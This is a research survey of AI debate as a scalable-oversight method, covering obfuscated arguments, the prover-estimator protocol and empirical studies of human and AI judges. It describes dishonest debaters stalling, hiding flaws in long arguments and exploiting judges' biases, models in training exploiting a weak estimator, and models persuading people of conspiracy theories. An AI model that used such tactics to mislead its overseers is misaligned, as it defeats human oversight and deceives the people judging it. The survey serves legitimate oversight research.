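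A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a problem that takes one turn to mention and several to answer, until the judge runs out of patience. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking whether swapping the order in which the debaters speak would significantly change the result. If it would, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### What the judge has to get right

Even a debate that runs its full course ends with a step the judge must check. The proofs show that, under their assumptions, an honest debater can lead any dispute to such a step, but not that a human judge will check it correctly.

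A dishonest claimant can win even when the judge is right about most steps. Suppose the judge of the 1,024 numbers always misreads one entry as 7 more than it is, but reads the other 1,023 correctly. A claimant who knows this can put its error in that entry and win every time.

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to, regardless of the arguments. They also weren't sure people could check a step of an argument in a subject they had never studied. A judge who has never heard of a "free functor" might still be able to see that a conclusion about free functors follows from three premises that both debaters accept. But one debater might slip in a step that only looks logical, and the other might miss it.

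Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for uncertain answers handles random disagreement between raters, but it treats the raters' usual answer as the correct one. If 75% of them wrongly see a flaw in a sound study about caffeine, a claimant who predicts 75% will win, and the review will leave the study out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still reach the right answer when human judgment is wrong about some questions.

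## Can a false argument win because nobody can find its flaw?

The challenger who exposed the false total of 1,024 numbers could add up each half and see which one was wrong. But people often know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. A physicist can be sure that a perpetual motion machine will not run but be unable to find the mistake in its inventor's hundred calculations. Both debaters are in this position when an argument is obfuscated.

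### Physics puzzles before lay judges

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI looked for ways that non-experts could get correct answers from experts (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). A year later, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described debates in which people played every part. Two people who understood physics debated a puzzle before a judge who knew less, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The puzzles included ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

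The team recruited its first judges online, but they were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. It then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges were careful but still needed help with the physics.

Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the team changed the rules to stop them. In free discussion, they could avoid precise answers and distract from the weak parts of their case, so the team divided the debate into rounds. In each round, the debaters stated a set of claims, objected to each other's, and took one disputed claim into the next round. Whoever won the last round won the debate. A dishonest debater could still make claims that were each true but misleading together, so the team let opponents dispute whether the claims favoured the answer.

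Debaters could also use a vague word early on and choose its meaning later, which cross-examination made harder. The team could not copy a person the way it could copy a model, so a teammate who had read the debate only up to the vague statement could answer questions about it. Debaters could also keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a claim the judge could check. In response, the team made debaters give up part of their score to choose the next claim.

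Exaggerated confidence needed a different remedy. Suppose the honest debater correctly says that a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team instead scored how strongly the outcome supported one debater over the other. On a logarithmic scale, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, and so loses on average.

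These rules catch debaters who are evasive, vague or inconsistent. But a debater who makes an obfuscated argument can set out every step clearly and answer every question consistently, because he doesn't know where the flaw is either.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano describe a way to hide the flaw in an argument for a false answer. The debater picks a related claim that would support the answer and that, as far as anyone can tell, has an even chance of being true. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it. One of these two steps must be wrong, because a false answer can't follow from a true claim, but the opponent can only guess which one to attack. If the debater splits both steps in the same way, there are four, each with a 25% chance of being the wrong one. After seven rounds in total, there are 128, and the chance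 that any given step is wrong is less than 1%.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, but nobody knows what they are. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X, and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could always tell which one was false could find the factors.

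Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is very hard, while finding a mistake in the proof that the test works would be much easier. Barnes and Christiano saw no such difference in the physics debates. As far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they had been studying, and they saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every step. Their work shows that skilled people can make such arguments, but they report no win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

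### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose a false claim rests on 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the claim is false but can't narrow down the error, so they give each step a 1% chance of being wrong. The judge has time to check only a few steps.

Now suppose a true claim rests on 100 sound steps, and a dishonest opponent repeats the honest debater's objection that one step is wrong, that they can't tell which, and that each has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who can't point to a mistake. A step the judge picks at random will always be sound if the claim is true, and 99 times out of 100 if it is false.

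A judge who starts at even odds and finds one step sound should be 50.25% sure of the claim. That rises to about 53% after 10 sound steps and 67% after 50. Reaching 91% takes 90 sound steps, which is nearly the whole argument.

A general rule for such arguments doesn't help. If sound and flawed ones are equally common, a judge who always accepts them will be right half the time, as will one who always rejects them. The first judge will accept any false claim whose flaw is hidden well enough, and the second will reject true claims that need long arguments. In the example of the bridge with 11 cables, a clever judge could infer from the opponent's silence that no cable was broken, but that inference is reliable only if the opponent would have found a broken cable.

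Judges can't identify a false argument by its length either, because honest arguments about physics are also long. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 100 steps and the doubts are independent, the judge should be only 37% sure that all the steps are right.

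Even an honest debater may not have come to believe the answer through the argument they present, so asking whether they did may not help the judge. A physicist, for example, may know the answer from long experience with similar problems, and have to construct a different argument for someone without that experience.

Following an obfuscated argument down to its details doesn't always expose a lie. A false claim still has at least one false part, but a challenger who can't tell which part is false has to guess. In the argument with 128 steps, the chance of guessing right seven times in a row is 1 in 128. The judge would have the same chance of finding the flaw by checking one step at random, so the challenger's guesses don't help.

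The 2018 theorem avoided this problem only by assuming unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with the power they have. Debaters might be able to verify an argument because it is short enough to search for flaws, or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

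### Making the liar find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol designed for arguments that can survive a few flaws. One AI model, the prover, defends an answer. Another, the estimator, says how likely each part of the defence is to be true, without having to find a flaw.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes.
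2. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims that would together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including the chance that particular ones are false together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until a human can judge the remaining claim directly.

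The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover first receives a small reward that depends on how strongly the estimator agrees with its answer. In each later round, the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability for the claim they support, and the prover predicts whether this will be higher or lower than the estimator's earlier figure for that claim. The prover gains in proportion to the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses if it predicted the wrong one. At the end, the human's verdict replaces the implied probability. Later rounds count for more, so that an estimator that has lied from the start should lose more when the prover catches it than it gained earlier.

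For the false claim with 100 steps, the estimator rates the claim false, puts the number of wrong steps at exactly one, and gives each step a 99% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent with one another, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. If it picks a step and argues that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is right and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so its average gain is exactly zero. To gain from lying, the prover would have to predict the flaw's location better than the estimator does.

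### The stability assumption

A dishonest estimator can give the same figures when all 100 steps are sound. It is then completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off about each step, so the prover can win very little by correcting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that an honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make only a small difference to the probability of the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

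probability that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × ε

where *ρ* is a number that measures how sensitive the argument is. Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. A proof in which every step must be right is unstable. In the table, the prover is lying, and the last column gives the chance of finding an error by checking one of the supporting studies or steps at random, if there are only just enough errors to make the conclusion false.

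| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Chance that one check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies support the drug, because 400 of 600 do | 100 | 4 | 25% |
| Most studies support the drug, because 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The theorem is true, because all 100 steps are right | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The weight of the rewards grows by a factor of *ρ* each round. Suppose the designers set *ρ* at 4 and the prover breaks its claim down only once. An honest prover then earns 0.0625 from a truthful estimator. With the 100-step proof, a lying estimator loses only 0.01, so its lie succeeds. With the 400 favourable studies, an estimator that denies the conclusion has to doubt at least one study by 25 points or contradict itself. The prover can pick that study and earn 0.25, so the estimator loses more by lying than by telling the truth.

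### What the proof guarantees

Let *d* be the number of times the prover breaks a claim down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer all its subclaims, it earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. They also prove that for any prover there is an estimator that limits its average reward to about 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 70% of the time would therefore earn about 70% of what an honest one could, so training by reward should favour honesty.

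This estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but the extra amount is feasible if the prover uses few subclaims at a time. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Spreading the 100-step proof over several rounds wouldn't make it stable, because the sensitivities of the rounds multiply. For example, seven rounds that each split a claim into two necessary halves have a combined sensitivity of 128.

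The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting it against the true answers, which nobody has in practice. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the protocol may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The two models must also have similar knowledge, because a prover that could locate the flaw could pick a sound step every time and collect its 0.01. Irving acknowledged in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), his and Brown-Cohen's shorter account of the protocol, that the result would not hold for a prover much stronger than the estimator.

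An early version of the work defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as coauthors found and corrected the error. This account follows their July 2026 revision.

An honest prover with no stable argument loses on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because a prover still gains nothing by making false claims. Barnes praised the mathematics in the same comments but said that the protocol does not solve the examples in her report with Christiano. She and Christiano had wanted to distinguish sound arguments with many uncertain steps from flawed ones, and she had never doubted that a judge could stay safe by ignoring both kinds.

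### Could a better protocol do without stability?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same problems. The prover says which subclaims are true, and its opponent calculates the argument's sensitivity, *ρ*. If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters to the conclusion, and the debate continues from there.

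If the prover is lying, each round has at least a 1 in *ρ* chance of leading to another false claim. If *ρ* is 4 and a debate has three rounds, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing the lie, so running 300 debates would expose it with a probability of about 99%. This guarantee holds for every question, not only on average.

The opponent in this protocol needs to know only how the argument fits together, not which subclaims are false. That makes the guarantee more robust, but it also removes much of the original reason for having an opponent, which was to use its knowledge to direct the judge to the flaw. Chen and colleagues use spot checks that need no opponent, but they rely on a special case of the same condition.

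Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking people questions. Such a protocol needs a number of answers roughly proportional to *ρ*^*d* to check an argument reliably, even with an honest opponent's help. For the 100-step proof, that means checking a large share of the steps. They leave open whether a protocol could do better with other information about how people judge.

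### How common are stable arguments?

A proposed safety case for systems trained by debate depends on true claims having stable arguments, but nobody knows how often they do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stable arguments in empirical science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion. For mathematics, they suggest that debaters could write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Some important claims fit neither description. Hundreds of tests may support the claim that a program is secure, but one exploitable bug makes the claim false.

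Barnes thinks it is easy to find things a model could know without having a compact, stable argument for them. She gives an example from Christiano, in which a model learns to translate a language without being shown correct translations. But she allows that such cases may be rare, and that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics. They might have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

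Irving said in 2025 that the scalable oversight experiments since his and Barnes's work had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Good results in those experiments therefore don't show that such arguments are rare.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with the prover-estimator protocol. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and debated answers to questions about long passages. Larger models stood in for the human who judges the final claim. Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every iteration to match the larger models' verdicts, and trained the prover by reward in every fifth iteration.

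The models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that conveyed no useful information, and they did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that training may fail to find the honest strategies that the theory recommends, and they deny that the models' small size fully explains the failure. Size may still have mattered a great deal, since even the untrained estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The experiment also used questions that Guan and Hou assumed any competent reader could answer from the passage, so it did not directly test arguments whose flaws neither side can find.

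## Do AI debates help judges reach the truth?

Guan and Hou tried to train their debaters, but most researchers have measured how often debates between off-the-shelf language models lead a judge to the right answer.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual design, which resembles the debate about Pashkov. The questions come from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Two models argue for different answers to a question about a text the judge cannot see, then swap answers and argue again, and the experimenters average the results.

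Hiding the text makes the judge weaker than the debaters, but in an artificial way. A future supervisor may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to follow the mathematics in them. In other experiments, the judge therefore sees everything but is less able than the debaters or knows less about the subject.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In the first results, from two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer hard QuALITY questions more accurately. The debates had one turn in the first study and two in the second.

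Later experiments had better results. In one by Michael and colleagues, judges were right more often after debates between people than after consultancies. One of the researchers, commenting online as phone.spinning, later wrote that more careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in the debates, but that this didn't seem true of the consultancies. This researcher and a colleague had judged 36 of the human debates and got all of them right. A judge with the average success rate of 84% would have had about a 1 in 500 chance of doing that, though these two presumably knew the format better than the other judges.

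Khan and colleagues, whose debates had helped both human and AI judges, also tested the effect of making debaters more persuasive. They had a model write several versions of an argument and kept the one that a judging model rated most convincing, a method called best-of-N selection. The judges became more accurate because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues then gave AI judges a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. On the other tasks the results were mixed. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier studies.

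### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the condition under which debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem. They were interested in debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts that determine which of a model's answers earn rewards in training.

In their experiments, a model called the proposer solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model then acts as a critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the solution and giving reasons. Neither role requires the model to defend an answer it considers wrong. A weaker model reads the exchange and judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer explains its solution without a critic.

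Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of the judge's approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. If a proposer is right 60% of the time and the judge approves everything, the judge's accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it never catches a mistake.

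The table shows how much macro-F1 changed, in hundredths, when a critic joined. The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves. Its first figure is without a critic and its second is with one.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with a critic | Judge checked the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
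| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be chance, and a simpler prompt cut the first to 7.3. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic recognised correct solutions better than the judge did when shown only the solution. The judges also treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges often summarised its remarks without testing them. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the models' general ability.

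Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement. Judges who also read the rebuttals gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In the theory of AI debate, by contrast, the debaters narrow a dispute over many rounds until the judge can settle it. One objection may have been enough here because a programming mistake is easy to confirm once someone names an input that makes the program fail.

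*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, added mathematics problems and also reported accuracy. Debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings, by statistically clear margins of 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. In one of these, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate won only because the proposer's defence had misled the judge in consultancy. The judge did no better after a debate than when it saw only the solution. Its macro-F1 was 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after the proposer defended it, and 0.746 after a debate.

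The judges also relied heavily on the critic being right. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems, which explains some of this drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. One reader called the method a "scaffolded grader", objecting that a critic who is free to agree is not an adversary, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. Their results support asking for a second opinion, but they did not test whether a debater determined to defend a falsehood would lose.

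Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* examines what happens when both sides try harder to win. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker model judged the combinations. The researchers used best-of-N selection to imitate the effect of training by reward. They measured whether the selected solution was correct, rather than whether the judge's verdict was correct.

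When the judge saw only solutions to programming problems, selecting the ones it liked best lowered the share that were correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference compared with ordinary ones. The main experiments used 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit. The critics also had no chance to think before writing. They sometimes listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Selection is also only a substitute for reinforcement learning, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses to train debaters.

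### When the judge is much weaker

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how well judges do as the gap in ability between them and the debaters grows. It paired many judges with many debaters and measured their general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. More capable judges were right more often on three of the four sets of questions. The debaters' ability made little difference, presumably because the honest and dishonest sides improved together.

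With debaters rated 400 points above the judge, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11, the estimated success rate was 51.7%. That is even after allowing for intermediate steps, in which a judge supervises a slightly stronger model that then supervises the next. The result doesn't show that debate works better than the paper's three other supervision games, which had success rates of 9% to 14% at the same gap, because a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. The estimate is also a warning about large gaps rather than a measurement of them, because it comes from straight lines fitted to the results.

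In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a very weak judge shouldn't have to choose between opponents. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one had been right. In a debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In their alternative, disagreement resolution, each model read the other's argument, looked for the premise or step that caused the disagreement, and could then change its answer. A weaker model gave the verdict in both cases.

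Judges were right 19.6% of the time with no help, 49.2% after debate, 57.0% after reading two arguments written independently, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. Accuracy was about 30 points higher after debate than with no help, but a judge who ignored the arguments and picked at random between the two answers would have scored 50%, because one of them was always right.

Disagreement resolution did better mainly because the judge had little left to decide. The advisers agreed on an answer at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases that Jiang and colleagues report. The judge's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on the advisers. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as advisers, judges were right 67.6% of the time, slightly above the 64.9% that the better of the two had scored alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, judges were right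 only 56.5% of the time, although the better of those two had been right 64.4% of the time, because the advisers had often persuaded each other of the wrong answer.

With stronger judges, debate outperformed disagreement resolution by about three points. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are honest. They consider both methods equally vulnerable to dishonest advisers. But debate was designed for models that argue to win, while a judge who accepts whatever two advisers agree on has no protection if both prefer the same falsehood.

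### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in the hidden-text experiments had no reason to favour either answer before the debate, but people supervising AI systems will often already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two opposed AI debaters or one AI adviser randomly assigned to defend the right or wrong answer. The AI systems could cite reference sources.

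Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics by about seven points each. Rahman and colleagues report that its advantage over a single adviser was larger for the mainstream group, at 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics. This is because the single adviser made the mainstream group less accurate and the sceptics more accurate. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of their sessions with one adviser and in 9% of their debates.

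Judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Each participant first said which of two general statements was true, for example that someone had developed reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one had. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants started with the false belief.

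Participants then chose between two more specific statements. The first was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The second was that the country paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. The honest debater cited Concorde, and the other debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". The participants then chose again.

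Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched to the right answer and four switched away from it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.028). Those who started with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, and the others from 62% to 70%.

Another 80 people questioned a single adviser, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Sixteen of them corrected a mistake and 18 abandoned a right answer. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 among people who read debates.

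The improvement after debates is encouraging, but a final accuracy of 57.6% in such a small group is not clearly better than guessing. The group also started unusually low compared with the average of about 48.5% across all the human experiments, so some of the gain may be recovery from an unlucky start.

Carro and colleagues asked 89 other people about a different aspect of the subject after the debate, to see whether they had learned anything more general. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first question, but this difference could easily be due to chance. More confident people were right more often. In the pooled results from people who read debates and answered the same question again, 61.3% of answers were right, rising to 74% among people who were at least 75% confident.

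### More than one judge

If individual judges are unreliable, a group might do better. Carro and colleagues sorted their participants' answers into 72 artificial groups of three people who had read the same debate. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the best result in the human experiments, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them.

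People who met in small groups scored 52.0% before reading a debate, 63.0% after reading it and 62.2% after discussing it, so talking to each other didn't improve their scores. Participants who discussed the debate with two AI models went from 50.5% at the start to 57.1% at the end, which was not a statistically clear improvement.

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the same debates. The table shows the accuracy of six models that had no instructions about what to believe. The changes in accuracy were statistically clear only for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B.

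| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

To imitate people with prior beliefs, the researchers then told some AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate helped some of these judges, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 judges stayed at about 51% overall, but debate pushed them further towards whatever they had been told to believe.

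The researchers also put these instructed judges into panels of three or seven that discussed each debate. Seven judges did no better than three. In panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who disagreed with the majority were under pressure to conform, and those who were right gave way more often than those who were wrong, even though they had been more confident. In panels of three, 25.8% of correct minority judges abandoned their answer, while 17.7% of mistaken ones adopted the right answer. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

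In panels of different models, by contrast, correct minorities gave way less often than mistaken ones, at 18.7% against 25.8% in panels of three and 11.1% against 27.8% in panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Pecher's mixed groups of models also improved, while groups of identical copies did not. However, Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the variety of models may not be the only cause. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven judges.

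Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones when the judges are all alike. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that judges told to hold a false belief committed to it more strongly. A model instructed to believe that supersonic aircraft never existed may keep giving that answer because of the instruction, regardless of the arguments.

### Why the results conflict

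It may seem odd that the same debates helped people and harmed some AI judges. Part of the explanation is that the AI judges had more to lose. If *s* is the share of judges who are right before the debate, *c* the share of mistaken judges who correct themselves, and *a* the share of correct judges who abandon their answer, then

change in accuracy = *c* × (1 − *s*) − *a* × *s*

In Carro and colleagues' main human experiment, about 35% of the judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one (*c*), and about 11% of those who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one (*a*). Only 41% were right at the start, so accuracy rose by 16 points. If judges who started at 85% switched at the same rates, their accuracy would fall by almost four points, because far fewer of them would have a mistake to correct. At these rates, debate lowers the accuracy of any group that starts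 above 77%. Judges who know more may be harder to talk out of a right answer, so the real threshold could be higher.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Khan and colleagues' AI judges couldn't see the story being debated, so a quotation from it could tell them something they had no other way to know. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments had probably met the relevant facts in training.

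They also consider whether debate works best when the judge is less able than the debaters, but not by too much. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability to benefit, and Gemma-3-4B too weak to follow the arguments. But the human judges improved even though they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters on these subjects.

Whether debate does better than consultancy depends on how often the adviser is right. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the adviser defended the wrong answer about half the time, and people's final accuracy was 84% when the adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong. If people had kept responding in the same way, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would have brought them to 70% accuracy, the same as debate, and a more reliable adviser would have done better than debate. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where the proposer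 gave its own answer, the stronger proposers were right between 55% and 78% of the time, a range that includes 70%. Someone supervising a system on questions that nobody can yet check would not know whether it was right more or less often than that.

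## How are judges misled, and what reduces it?

Plato's orator beat the doctor because he was the better speaker. AI debate removes that advantage by using two equally able models, but a judge may still respond to things that have little to do with the truth, such as an argument's length. When a debater wins by triggering a judge's errors instead of by being right, researchers call it judge exploitation or judge hacking.

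### Slanted arguments about detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument could change people's verdicts. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each debater described the scene, argued its case and rebutted the other's. Both were told to interpret the evidence in the story but not to invent any.

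The researchers then had a model rewrite one side's case in one of four styles. One style exploited anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to whatever they hear first. The others made the case longer, added logical fallacies, or added technical-sounding language that contributed nothing. They applied each style sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the side accusing the innocent suspect, to see whether it helped whoever used it.

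Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the real culprit. On average, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer cases, but none was statistically significant alone because too few people saw each style. The longer cases also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have been responding to that reason rather than to the length.

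If the true side wins 60% of plain debates, a shift of this size would lower its win rate to about 51% when only its opponent adopts one of these styles. The effects might cancel if both sides adopted one, but Liu and colleagues did not test that.

The experiment may exaggerate how easily style misleads people. Six AI judges read each slanted debate first, and the researchers kept it only if at least one judge moved toward the slanted side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore describe arguments selected for their influence, although training by reward would also select for influence. The other side's speeches were also unchanged from the plain version, so that side could not point out the fallacy or explain the jargon.

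Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the speaker accusing the real culprit went first and 41% when that speaker went second. So they chose the first speaker 63% of the time when that speaker was right and 59% when that speaker was wrong, a truth advantage of only four points. But each story kept the same speaking order throughout, and with only four stories we can't be sure how much of the pattern came from the order and how much from the strength of each case.

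### Persuasion without an opponent

Long arguments may persuade people because they contain more claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Of eight strategies, telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point.

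The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since another model that was told to make things up made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. Perhaps a model that makes 25 claims in one conversation runs out of reliable ones.

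If falsehood itself gives no advantage, an opponent who exposes it should do well. But the opponent may not have time to answer 25 claims, and a judge may credit the unanswered ones.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each of 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

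| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

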